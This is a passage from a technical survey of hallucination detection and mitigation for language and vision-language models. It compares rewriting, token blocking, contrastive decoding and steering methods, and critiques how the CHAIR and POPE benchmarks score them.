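A rewrite can save an answer that the operator would otherwise withhold, but it takes several seconds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, describe a service that Microsoft built into its products. They tested GPT-4 as the rewriter with two prompts. The first had GPT-4 reason at length and rewrite the whole text, which removed 66.0% of hallucinations and took 587 tokens on average, or 11.7 seconds at 50 tokens per second. The second had it reason less and rewrite only the faulty sentences, which removed 44.7% and took 130 tokens, or 2.6 seconds.

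Over a month of live traffic, the service flagged and blocked 3.2% of outputs without rewriting. When it rewrote the flagged outputs and checked them again, it blocked only 0.58%. Rewriting barely changed the median and P95 delays, because few outputs needed it, but it raised the P98 delay from 2.4 seconds to 7.1.

The 82% drop, from 3.2% to 0.58%, is in the share of outputs that the service blocks, not the share that contain errors, so a faulty rewrite that passes the second check counts as a success. In a separate test on 630 summary points, a human reviewer found that 15 of 25 flags were right and that rewriting had fixed 10 of those 15 errors. The rewriter also changed the other 10 flagged points, which had been correct. GPT-4 judged over 80% of the flags on live traffic to be correct, but it had also labelled the monitor's training data, so it probably shares some of the monitor's mistakes.

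Rewriting keeps more of an answer than deletion does, but leaves more errors. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three repairs on 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. A checker compared each claim with the source. The system then deleted the unsupported claims, replaced them with text from the source, or had a small language model rewrite them. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the system could still delete the claim.

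One answer included a woman's arrest on 26 March and her possible 15-year prison term, but only the prison term was in the source. Deletion removed both details, while rewriting kept the prison term. Replacement sometimes went badly wrong, as when it exchanged a claim about a restaurant's ambience for a sentence about its menu.

Three language models then judged whether each repaired answer still contained a hallucination.

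| Repair | Claims kept | Hallucinated, per Qwen | Hallucinated, per Llama | Hallucinated, per Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

The judges rank the repairs in the same order, but their percentages are unreliable. Before any repair, they found hallucinations in 74% to 98% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean.

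The human annotations give a better estimate of the effect of deletion. Among the claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to these annotations, the checker picked out 86% of the unsupported claims and 27% of the supported ones. Deleting every claim it picked out would cut the share of unsupported claims from 17.4% to 3.9%, but would also remove those supported claims. When the detector flagged a clean answer by mistake, the system edited it 83.5% of the time.

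Rewriting can also introduce new errors. In Masimov and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 rewrote the flagged claims for up to three rounds, stopping early if the checker flagged nothing. Many flags concerned the same claim, so the audit grouped them into 59 distinct real errors and 75 distinct false alarms. Rewriting fully corrected 38 of the 59 errors (64%) and softened 8 others into more defensible claims. It also turned 15 of the 75 wrongly flagged claims (20%) into errors. In the final answers, the checker still flagged 49 real errors, and rewriting had introduced 17 of them (35%).

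Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, and that the system cut hallucinated content roughly tenfold. Both figures leave out errors that the checker accepted. From the internist's review of 100 accepted claims, they estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452. If rewriting left those errors in place, the total fell from about 736 (284 + 452) to 501 (49 + 452), a reduction of about a third. Given the margin of error on the 3.2%, the reduction could be anywhere from 19% to 62%. If the accepted errors are spread evenly, about a fifth of the final answers contain at least one.

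How well rewriting works also depends on which model does it. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, showed four models their own flagged statements and asked them to revise. GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and Qwen3-32B hallucinated less afterwards. Llama-3.2-3B, by far the smallest, did not improve and introduced the most new contradictions. An operator with a small generator should probably have a larger model do the rewriting.

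### Correcting an answer in progress

Some systems correct an answer before it is finished. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used probes to flag doubtful names, dates and other claims while Gemma-3-12B was writing. At each flag, the system used a separate prompt to have the model keep, retract or correct the claim. It then inserted any retraction or correction into the answer, and the model continued from there. The team also trained the model on this task, using other probes to score its attempts.

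Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations, but only 13 of those 58 percentage points came from resolving flagged errors. Another 10 came from the training, which made the generator more accurate even with the monitor off. The remaining 35 came from the inserted corrections, which led the generator to make fewer errors in the rest of the answer. Without the training, the monitor and corrections together reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%.

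The probes caught 56% of the trained generator's hallucinations. The generator corrected 22% of those, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%, so it replaced only about 12% of all its hallucinations with the right fact. Retracting is much easier than correcting. Among the attempts the team collected to train the scoring probes, 69% of retractions were right, but only 15% of corrections were, and 3% of corrections introduced a new error.

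The corrections are also slow. They averaged about 180 tokens during training, or 3.6 seconds each at 50 tokens per second, and a long answer can need several. For the 58% result, the system generated 32 candidates for each correction and picked the best, so it could not show a correction until all 32 were complete. In rare cases, repeated corrections caused the rest of the answer to degenerate.

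Speech gives a monitor more time than text does. In *Real-Time Hallucination Correction at Zero Latency Cost*, Dinne, Alluri and Maiti describe a checker for telephone agents made by their employer, Giga, which sells voice and chat agents. A language model can write a 30-word reply in about a second, but speaking it takes 10 to 12 seconds. While the audio plays, another model checks each sentence in about 3 seconds. If it finds an error before the caller hears it, the system replaces the audio. If the caller has already heard the error, the agent says that it needs to correct itself.

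The caller hears eight or nine words in 3 seconds, so an error near the start of a reply usually reaches them before the correction does. Dinne and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Lewandowsky and colleagues, which found that people often keep relying on misinformation even when they believe and remember the retraction.

Dinne and colleagues report that in 1.2 million turns of live conversation, the hallucination rate fell from 4–5% to under 1%, with false positives below 0.3%. This is a company's account of its own product. It counts an error as corrected even if the caller heard it first, and it includes only errors that the checker or human reviewers found. Dinne and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how many other errors there were.

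They also found that when notes about past corrections stayed in the conversation, the agent hedged twice as often, with phrases such as "if I'm not mistaken", even when its answers were right. The system now deletes each note after use.

### Blocking the token before the generator chooses it

Beccard (2026), in *LettucePrevent*, describes a way to stop an unsupported word from appearing at all. The system adds a check to each step of generation:

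1. It takes the generator's most probable candidates for the next token.
2. A detector compares each candidate with the source document.
3. The system gives unsupported candidates a large penalty, which makes them very unlikely.
4. The generator chooses from the adjusted list.

To save time, the system can skip the check when the top candidate's probability is above a set level.

The simplest detector is a rule that blocks any number that does not appear in the source. Suppose a report gives revenue of 2400 million in 2021 and 3100 million in 2022. The rule blocks 3200, but it lets the generator give 2400 as the figure for 2022, because that number is in the report. It also blocks the correct statement that revenue grew by 29%. Beccard recommends the rule for extracting facts from documents, not for tasks that need arithmetic.

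Beccard tested the rule on 942 RAGTruth summaries and tested a neural detector with 68 million parameters on 450 other RAGTruth prompts. The table shows the number of unsupported items with and without blocking, and the added generation time.

| Generator | Unsupported digits, number rule | Added time | Unsupported phrases, neural detector | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68 → 23 (−66%) | 5% | 1,808 → 1,741 (−4%, not significant) | 102% |
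| Mistral 7B | 157 → 22 (−86%) | 9% | 2,232 → 2,269 (+2%, not significant) | 144% |
| Llama-2 7B | 71 → 25 (−65%) | 6% | 2,837 → 2,082 (−27%) | 742% |

The number rule adds about half a second to three quarters of a second per summary. Its reductions apply only to numbers written as digits, but the generators sometimes wrote numbers as words. Beccard's thesis, *Real-time Prevention of Factual Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), reports a reduction of 52% to 65% when both are counted. About two dozen unsupported numbers in digits also remained in each generator's summaries, although the rule should have blocked them all. Beccard suspects the cause is beam search, in which the generator develops several drafts at once, so a number blocked in one draft can return through another.

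The neural detector is meant to catch any unsupported claim, but its recall is only 44% and its F1 39%. When it misses an error, the generator continues unchanged, and each false alarm forces the generator to use a word it had ranked lower. With Llama-2, the only generator that improved significantly, blocking added an average of 72 seconds per text, and the slowest text took 251 seconds.

Beccard attributes the difference between generators to how they split text into tokens, since the detector learned from text split by Llama-3.1's method. But Llama-2 was also the only generator for which the detector checked every step, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Llama-2's method also differs from Llama-3.1's, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens rather than 128,000.

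Even the 27% is uncertain, because the smaller LettuceDetect model counted the unsupported phrases and no person checked them. It found more hallucinations in Llama-2's texts than in Mistral's, whereas RAGTruth's human annotators found more in Mistral's. LettuceDetect and the blocking detector were also trained on the same dataset, so LettuceDetect may miss the same errors as the blocking detector.

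## Monitoring models that describe images

A vision-language model takes an image and a prompt and writes text about the image. Its best-studied hallucination is describing an object that is not in the picture, such as a dog on an empty bench.

Most published methods for handling hallucinations in image descriptions change the model's choice of the next word instead of flagging errors, so they have no recall or false-positive rate to measure. Researchers run the model with and without the method and count the invented objects, usually with the CHAIR and POPE tests.

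### How CHAIR and POPE are scored

CHAIR scores captions. It finds the object words in each caption, compares them with human labels for the image, and gives two figures:

CHAIR-S = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

CHAIR-I = invented object mentions / all object mentions

For example, a model might describe a photograph of a man with an umbrella on a bench as "A man with an umbrella sits on a bench beside a dog and a street lamp." The photograph contains no dog or lamp. CHAIR counts four objects in the caption (person, umbrella, bench and dog) but not the lamp. One of the four is invented, so CHAIR-I is 25% and the caption counts as hallucinated. If a second caption names six objects, all real, the two captions together have a CHAIR-S of 50% and a CHAIR-I of 10%.

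The lamp does not count because CHAIR recognises only the 80 kinds of object labelled in MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* that CHAIR does not count invented objects outside this list. It also does not count wrong colours or positions.

POPE consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The right answer is "yes" for half of them. Its three versions differ in the absent objects they include. The random version uses any object, the popular version uses common ones, and the adversarial version uses objects that often appear alongside what is in the picture, such as a fork when the photograph shows a plate.

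For the bench photograph, POPE might ask about three objects that are present (a person, a bench and an umbrella) and three that are not (a dog, a car and a chair). A model that answers "yes" for the person, bench and dog and "no" for the rest gets four of six right, an accuracy of 67%. The model hallucinated the dog and missed the umbrella. Accuracy counts these errors equally, so a method can raise its POPE score by missing fewer objects, without removing any hallucinations.

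### Correcting the finished caption

Woodpecker, a system from 2023, checks a caption after a vision-language model has written it. A language model picks out the objects in the caption and writes questions about them. An object detector and a second vision-language model answer the questions from the image, and the language model then rewrites the caption to fit the answers.

This design needs only the image and the text, so it also works with commercial models. However, the operator can't stream the caption, and any mistake by the detector goes into the corrected version.

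### Comparing the output with that from a degraded image

Contrastive decoding runs the model twice for every token, once on the original input and once on a degraded one. A model that can barely see the image should fall back on habits of language, such as mentioning a fork whenever there is a plate. Subtracting the second prediction from the first is meant to remove those habits. For each candidate token, the system computes

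z = (1 + α) × z(original) − α × z(degraded),

where each z is a logit, the score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. The strength of the contrast, α, is usually 1.

Suppose the picture shows a plate but no fork. With the original image, "fork" scores 2.0 and "plate" 1.8, so the model would probably write "fork". With the degraded image, "fork" scores 2.2 and "plate" 0.8. The contrast gives "fork" 2 × 2.0 − 2.2 = 1.8 and "plate" 2 × 1.8 − 0.8 = 2.8, so "plate" now has the higher score.

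Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), the best-known version, adds noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) puts a misleading instruction before the prompt, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative parts of the image. Subtraction can also promote absurd tokens, so all three versions discard any token whose original probability is less than a fraction β of the top token's (0.1 by default in VCD). This "plausibility constraint", meant as a safeguard, accounts for much of the benefit that researchers have credited to the subtraction.

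*ONLY* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second run by recomputing a single layer of the model with only some of its attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the earlier text and on the image. It keeps the heads whose attention is spread widely over the text relative to the image. This produces a prediction biased towards language habits. If this prediction is close to the original, ONLY adds the two. Otherwise, it subtracts the biased one, as in the formula above.

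### Steering the model towards the image

Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026) present BRACS in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*. The method changes the model's activations when its attention to the image drops. To test whether attention is a useful signal of hallucination, they sorted about 3,000 object words from captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, into nine groups by how strongly the model was attending to the image when it wrote them. In the lowest-attention group, about 28% of the words were invented, compared with 9% to 12% in the higher-attention groups. The signal is real but weak, since about 72% of the words in the lowest-attention group were correct.

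At each token, BRACS computes an attention score h in several layers and compares it with a threshold τ. It then adds this correction to the activations:

correction = max(0, τ − h) × g / ‖g‖²,

where g is the direction in which the activations must move to raise h fastest, and ‖g‖ is its length. If h is at or above τ, the correction is zero. If τ is −5, h is −6 and ‖g‖² is 4, the correction is 0.25g, which raises h by 0.25 × 4 = 1, exactly back to the threshold. No smaller change would be enough.

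Jana and colleagues present this selectivity as the method's main advantage, and they show a caption in which a version that steers at every step added a pink cup and a traffic light. But on POPE's adversarial questions, BRACS left only about 16% of layers unsteered. It generated 22.1 tokens per second, 80% of the normal speed, so each token took 25% longer.

In *CAI*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) steer the model all the time, whatever the user asks. They noticed that LLaVA-1.5 attends more to an image when asked to describe it than when asked a specific question about it. Before deployment, they measure this difference on 1,000 questions and find the attention heads where it is clearest. The method then adds the average difference to the output of 100 heads, which raises the time per output token from 36.0 to 36.5 milliseconds. On captions of up to 64 tokens, CHAIR-S fell from 20.8 to 17.2.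 Stronger steering, with the method's settings doubled, lowered it only to 18.6.

An operator who wants a flag rather than a changed caption could use a score proposed by Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*. A separate model first divides the image into kinds of region, such as dog, sofa and floor. For each object word, the score is

reliability = M × (1 − E),

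where M is the share of the word's attention that goes to the image and E measures how evenly that attention is spread over the kinds of region, from 0 (all on one) to 1 (perfectly even). A word that gives 40% of its attention to the image, mostly on the dog, might have an E of 0.2 and a score of 0.32. With the same 40% spread evenly, it would score 0. Song and colleagues stored the region maps for reuse in their evaluation, whereas a live service would have to compute a map for each new image, and its delay should include that step.

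### Checking object words with a separate model

Tamjidi, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models*, check object words before the model writes them. Their method, TTH, uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches an image. At each token, it follows these steps:

1. It takes the generator's 10 most probable candidates and picks out those that a dictionary lists as objects. If there are fewer than two, it does nothing.
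2. CLIP scores each object in a phrase such as "a photo of a jacket" against the image.
3. TTH stretches the CLIP scores to cover the same range as the generator's own scores.
4. It mixes the two sets of scores: new score = H × CLIP score + (1 − H) × generator's score.

H is the generator's uncertainty among the object candidates, from 0 to 1. Suppose the generator scores "hoodie" 5.4 and "jacket" 5.0, while CLIP scores "jacket" higher. The generator's two scores are close, so H is 0.97, and TTH corrects the word to "jacket" by changing the scores to about 5.0 for "hoodie" and 5.4 for "jacket". If the generator had scored "jacket" only 2.4, H would be 0.28 and "hoodie" would still score higher, at 4.6 to 3.2. Like other methods based on uncertainty, TTH does little about errors the model makes with confidence.

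The stretching in step 3 is also risky. With two candidates, the one CLIP scores higher always receives the generator's higher score and the other the lower one, even if their CLIP scores are nearly equal. When an invented object is the only object among the 10 candidates, CLIP never scores it. Tamjidi and colleagues acknowledge that TTH does not check colours or sizes and is of limited use for yes/no questions.

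On captions by LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S fell to 14.3, from 19.5 with ordinary beam search (several drafts at once). For MiniGPT-4, another early open model, it fell from 30.1 to 20.3.

### Delay and error reduction on one model

Wan and colleagues timed several methods on LLaVA-1.5 with captions of up to 128 tokens. Their comparison includes OPERA, a form of beam search. OPERA penalises drafts in which new words rely too heavily on a few earlier ones, and it can go back and choose again. The test uses 500 images, so the last column gives CHAIR-S as a number of captions out of 500.

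| Method | Time per caption | Slowdown | CHAIR-S | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.47 s | – | 55.0 | 275 |
| VCD | 6.97 s | 2.0× | 54.4 | 272 |
| OPERA | 24.70 s | 7.1× | 52.6 | 263 |
| Woodpecker | 10.68 s | 3.1× | 57.6 | 288 |
| ONLY | 3.70 s | 1.07× | 49.8 | 249 |

VCD doubled the delay and removed invented objects from 3 captions in 500. With samples of this size, two equally accurate methods could differ by up to about 6 points by chance, or somewhat less here because all the methods described the same images. VCD's gain could therefore be due entirely to chance, as could part of ONLY's 5.2-point gain.

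Woodpecker took three times as long and did worse than no correction, though the difference is within chance. Tamjidi and colleagues also found a higher (worse) CHAIR-S with Woodpecker on two of three models. On LLaVA-1.5, its CHAIR-S was 23.9, compared with 20.4 for greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable token). This may be because a corrector that consults a detector can add objects as well as remove them. Woodpecker's results come from old components, and it would probably do better with a current language model and detector.

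Published slowdowns for the same method vary widely, as OPERA's figures show.

| Method | Whole caption, Wan and colleagues | Time to first token, Li and colleagues | Time per output token, Li and colleagues | Whole item, Tamjidi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 2.0× | 1.6× | 2.7× | – |
| OPERA | 7.1× | 1.1× | 1.9× | 8× |

Li and colleagues report two separate delays, while Wan and colleagues timed complete captions, but that difference alone can't explain the gap. At Li and colleagues' rates, a 100-token caption would take 3.7 seconds without OPERA and 7.0 seconds with it, still only 1.9 times as long.

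The text that Li and colleagues timed may explain more of the difference. They list their delays beside accuracy on POPE, where an answer can be a single word. If they timed those answers, OPERA would have had almost no earlier text to go back over. The number of drafts that OPERA kept may also have differed. For captions, the figures of 7 and 8 times are the safer guide, because two teams obtained them independently from complete outputs.

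TTH slowed the model from 0.72 to 0.59 images per second, adding about 0.3 seconds per image. Tamjidi and colleagues measured this with greedy decoding, but the CHAIR-S of 14.3 comes from a run with three drafts at once. They plot the two figures as one result, although an operator would not get both from the same settings.

### POPE gains from answering "yes" more often

Contrastive decoding's reputation rests largely on its POPE scores. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that it improves these scores mainly by making the model answer "yes" more often. On the random version of the test, LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding answers "yes" to 39.2% of questions, although the correct share is 50%. VCD, a contrastive decoding method, raises this to 46.4%, and accuracy rises from 87.1% to 88.6%.

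Yin and colleagues built two sham methods to show that any push towards "yes" would work. One asks the model in the prompt to answer "yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the model gives "yes" and "no" similar probabilities. Neither gives the model any new information about the image.

Half of the questions are about absent objects, so the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers are enough to calculate the rates of both kinds of error. The table gives these rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

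| Method | Accuracy, random | Absent objects affirmed | Present objects missed | Accuracy, adversarial | Absent objects affirmed | Present objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 87.1% | 2.1% | 23.7% | 83.6% | 9.0% | 23.8% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 7.8% | 15.0% | 81.9% | 21.2% | 15.0% |
| Sham: prompt | 87.6% | 2.6% | 22.2% | 83.7% | 10.3% | 22.3% |
| Sham: close calls | 89.6% | 4.6% | 16.2% | 83.6% | 16.5% | 16.3% |

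On the random version, VCD raised the hallucination rate from 2.1% of absent objects to 7.8%. Its accuracy still rose, because it missed fewer real objects and this more than offset the added hallucinations. On the adversarial version, VCD more than doubled the hallucinations and its accuracy fell. The second sham method beat VCD on both versions.

The same calculation can be done for any method with a published accuracy and F1 score. It shows that two of the steering methods, BRACS and CAI, helped the model notice more of the objects present, which is useful, but did not reduce hallucinations on the adversarial version of the test. Jana and colleagues report that BRACS raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 on that version from 82.1% to 83.0%. The calculation implies that the model said 12.6% of absent objects were present, up from 8.1%, and missed 20% of real ones, down from 25%. With CAI, the share of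 absent objects that the model said were present rose from about 15% to 17%, and the share of real objects it missed fell from 27% to 15%.

ONLY's published precision and recall imply that it reduced the share of absent objects that LLaVA-1.5 said were present from 31% to 29% in the adversarial version and from 19% to 10% in the random version. But Wan and colleagues compared it with a baseline that is easy to beat, sampling, in which the model picks each token at random according to its probability.

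### Gains from greedy decoding

Sampling is a poor way to answer a yes/no question. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 is asked whether there is a cell phone in a photograph that doesn't contain one, and it gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding always answers "no", while sampling wrongly answers "yes" 8.8% of the time. The plausibility constraint removes this error without any contrast, because with β = 0.1 it discards every token with a probability below 9.12%, including "yes".

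Yin and colleagues then tested the constraint alone on POPE questions about a different set of images. With only the constraint, LLaVA-1.5-7B came within 0.1 points of its accuracy with VCD on the popular and adversarial versions. On the random version, the constraint accounted for 1.6 points of VCD's 2.8-point gain, and the rest came with a large increase in "yes" answers.

Bendre and colleagues ran the same control on captions in July 2026 with two newer models. The table gives CHAIR-S for captions of up to 1,024 tokens.

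| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding had the lowest score on every model, and it runs the model once per token instead of twice. The constraint alone also beat VCD, which adds a contrast to the same constraint, so the contrast made the captions worse. Yin and colleagues also got worse captions when they applied VCD to greedy decoding, with CHAIR-S rising from 21.6 to 25.4.

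Another control replaced the contrast with random numbers that had the same average and spread. For VCD on LLaVA-1.5, this lowered CHAIR-S from 57.2 to 51.4. The error rate should have risen if VCD's adjustments carried information about the image. For SID, CHAIR-S was 51.8 with the contrast and 51.5 with the random numbers.

On POPE, Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's question-specific adjustments with the average adjustment, which shifted every answer towards "yes" by the same amount. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.5%. The best fixed shift reached 86.9%, but they chose it using the same 9,000 questions they tested it on, so the average is the fairer comparison.

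When LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes", VCD's adjustment could hardly distinguish absent objects from present ones (an AUC of 0.52), and it pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes". The degraded image still contains much of the evidence about which objects are present, so the subtraction cancels that evidence along with the language habits.

A probe on the same model's activations separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.88. Bendre and colleagues trained probes on every layer to find where the information that distinguishes absent objects from present ones first appears, and they could detect it by layer 8 of 32. The result also suggests that a linear probe would be a better monitor than the contrast, since the probe adds almost no delay.

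Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that their internal analysis covers only one model and one test, and that larger models and newer contrastive methods might behave differently. SID is a partial exception even in their own data. Among the most likely candidates for each word in LLaVA-1.5's captions, it raised the scores of 59% of the real objects and lowered those of 61% of the invented ones, as a contrastive method should, but it still did no better than random numbers on CHAIR.

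ONLY lowered CHAIR-S by 5.2 points compared with sampling, but it includes the same plausibility constraint that alone lowered CHAIR-S by 4.0 points in Bendre and colleagues' test. ONLY's final score of 49.8 is close to the 50.0 they reported for greedy decoding, although the two are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues stopped captions at 128 tokens. Jana and colleagues used a closer limit of 140 tokens, and plain greedy decoding scored 47.8 on the same model, so ONLY may offer no advantage over greedy decoding.

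BRACS does better. Its headline result used a form of sampling, with which it lowered CHAIR-S by 9.4 points, from 56.6 to 47.2. Switching to greedy decoding without BRACS would have lowered it by 8.8 points. But when Jana and colleagues added BRACS to greedy decoding, CHAIR-S fell from 47.8 to 40.0, a further 7.8 points. CAI's reduction of 3.6 points is also measured against greedy decoding.

An operator who uses sampling for image descriptions should therefore try greedy decoding before adding a monitor. Greedy decoding adds no delay, and in these tests it removed more hallucinations than contrastive decoding did.

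### How shorter captions lower the score

CHAIR-S depends heavily on length, because a longer caption has more chances to contain an error.

Wan and colleagues' results at two length limits show how large the effect is. The figures are for sampling without any added method.

| Model | CHAIR-S, 64 tokens | CHAIR-S, 128 tokens | CHAIR-I, 64 tokens | CHAIR-I, 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.2 | 55.0 | 9.4 | 16.3 |
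| InstructBLIP | 31.2 | 57.0 | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Qwen-VL | 33.6 | 52.0 | 12.9 | 16.5 |

Halving the token limit lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by 28.8 points, more than five times the reduction from ONLY. CAI's score of 17.2 was measured at 64 tokens and BRACS's 40.0 at 140, so comparing them directly would wrongly suggest that CAI is far better.

CHAIR-I also rises with caption length, so the later parts contain more errors per object. A model usually names the main things first and then moves on to details it recognizes less reliably. An application that needs only the main content could ask for one or two sentences.

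Vague captions lower CHAIR, as short ones do. If the model in the earlier example had written "something on the ground" instead of "a dog", the caption would have scored perfectly. A method that makes captions shorter or vaguer will therefore lower CHAIR even if the model is no better at identifying what is in the image.

Jana and colleagues therefore report recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions, alongside CHAIR. With greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5, BRACS reduced recall only from 78.9% to 77.3%. SPIN, a rival method that suppresses some attention heads, reduced CHAIR-S from 47.8 to 43.2, but it also reduced recall to 73.7% and raised CHAIR-I from 13.0 to 14.4. SPIN's captions had fewer chances to be wrong, but a larger share of the objects they named were invented. On Qwen-VL-Chat, SPIN lowered CHAIR-S from 46.6 to 31.0 and recall by 3.2 points, a trade-off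 many operators would accept.

Tamjidi and colleagues do not report recall for TTH, but another of their tests allows an estimate. It checks whether captions mention particular objects, some present in the image and some absent. If half of those objects are present, as in POPE, the reported accuracy and precision imply that LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned about 65% of the present objects with TTH and 64% with ordinary beam search. TTH's lower CHAIR-S therefore does not seem to come from captions that mention fewer of the objects present.

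Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, combine the two concerns in one caption score:

caption score = 2 × (1 − hallucination rate) × coverage / (1 − hallucination rate + coverage)

Coverage is the share of the image's objects that the caption mentions. A model that never hallucinates but mentions only a third of the objects scores 50%. Long and colleagues tested three methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including VTI, which shifts the model's activations by a fixed amount. The last column gives accuracy on yes/no questions from the AMBER test.

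| Method | Caption score, MS COCO | Caption score, AMBER | Yes/no accuracy, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 76.5 | 83.9 |
| VCD | 72.7 | 76.5 | 83.8 |
| OPERA | 73.7 | 76.3 | 84.5 |
| VTI | 50.2 | 47.7 | 85.9 |

VCD and OPERA made almost no difference to the captions. VTI had the best yes/no accuracy of the four methods, so a buyer who saw only that result would have chosen it, but its captions were by far the worst. Unless VTI also increased hallucinations, its MS COCO score implies that coverage fell from 64% to about 35%, meaning the captions left out nearly half of what they used to mention.

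### Errors in the labels and the judges

CHAIR counts an object as invented if the human labels do not include it. Labellers sometimes overlook objects, such as a chair at the edge of the photograph, so CHAIR can count a correct mention as an error. POPE's questions about MS COCO images have the same weakness. If the labels omit the chair, the expected answer is "no", and a correct "yes" counts as wrong.

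Long and colleagues relabelled MS COCO images for 160 kinds of object, marking each kind as present or absent in every image. A vision-language model did the labelling, and people checked samples. Qwen2.5-VL had a hallucination rate of 15.1% and a coverage of 64.3% by the original labels, compared with 11.8% and 50.5% by the new ones. Missing labels probably explain part of the drop in the hallucination rate, but the new list covers twice as many kinds of object, so the change does not measure label errors alone.

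The new labels are not perfect either. Long and colleagues accepted each kind of object once a random sample of 30 images showed no mistakes. After each failure, they repeated the check with a new sample. A kind of object with mistakes in 5% of its images would still pass a single check about one time in five.

Without labels, researchers often use a language model as the judge, and its verdicts can be inconsistent. Li and colleagues give an example from MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images. LLaVA-1.5's description of a wet city street included a bus and a fire hydrant. GPT-4, comparing the answer with a human description, labeled both objects as hallucinations and rated the answer 1. With CAI on, LLaVA-1.5's answer again included a bus and a fire hydrant, and added a stop sign and several traffic lights. GPT-4 found no hallucination and rated it 5. Li and colleagues present this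 as a success for CAI. They report that CAI lowered the hallucination rate on the whole set from 63.5% to 51.0%, a difference of about 12 answers, so a few inconsistent verdicts would noticeably change the measured reduction.

### Results on newer models

The critical results also hold for newer models. VCD was worse than greedy decoding on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, both from 2025, and neither VCD nor OPERA improved Qwen2.5-VL's caption score by more than half a point on the original labels. However, VCD raised Qwen2.5-VL's overall score on PhD, another hallucination benchmark, from 66.6 to 69.2. Given the POPE results, this gain can't be attributed to fewer hallucinations without a breakdown of the two kinds of error.

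There is much less evidence for the methods that looked most promising. Jana and colleagues tested BRACS on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, both from 2023. They expect it to extend to newer models but say an operator might have to choose the layers again. Its accuracy depends heavily on the settings. Only one of the four thresholds they tried on LLaVA-1.5 gave higher accuracy than no steering on POPE's adversarial questions, and starting the steering at the first layer cut accuracy from 83.6% to 64.9%. They also chose the settings using the same questions on which they report results. The published tests of ONLY, CAI and TTH also use models from 2023 or early 2024.

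Changing the generator may reduce hallucinations more than adding a monitor. In Bendre and colleagues' test, greedy decoding had a CHAIR-S of 50.0 on LLaVA-1.5 and 22.8 on Qwen2.5-VL, a model of the same size. That gap is several times larger than any reduction BRACS achieved on LLaVA-1.5, though part of it could reflect differences in caption length.

Operators who can retrain an open model can also reduce hallucinations without slowing caption writing. Long and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-VL for each part of a caption that named real objects and penalised each part that named an invented one. Its hallucination rate on MS COCO fell from 15.1% to 13.4%, and coverage rose from 64.3% to 73.7%. Standard training methods that reward or penalise the whole caption at once lowered the caption score from 73.2 to between 52 and 67, because the models learned to mention fewer objects.

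Customers of commercial models can use few of these methods. BRACS, ONLY and CAI need access to the model's internal layers, and contrastive decoding and TTH need to change its token scores as it generates text. Customers' remaining options are to request shorter captions, set a low sampling temperature where the provider allows it, and have a separate model check the finished caption.

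## Filtering false detections from object detectors

An object detector for driving draws boxes around objects and gives each one a label from a fixed list, such as car, pedestrian or traffic light. If "horse" is not on the list, the detector may ignore a horse on the road or label it as something else. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector trained on BDD-100K, a large set of driving images, drew more than 1,000 boxes labelled "pedestrian" on roughly 1,000 pictures of horses.

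A detector's confidence score is a poor indicator of false detections. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) gives an example in which a detector labels a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. A runtime filter therefore uses the detector's internal features instead.

### How a feature-distance filter works

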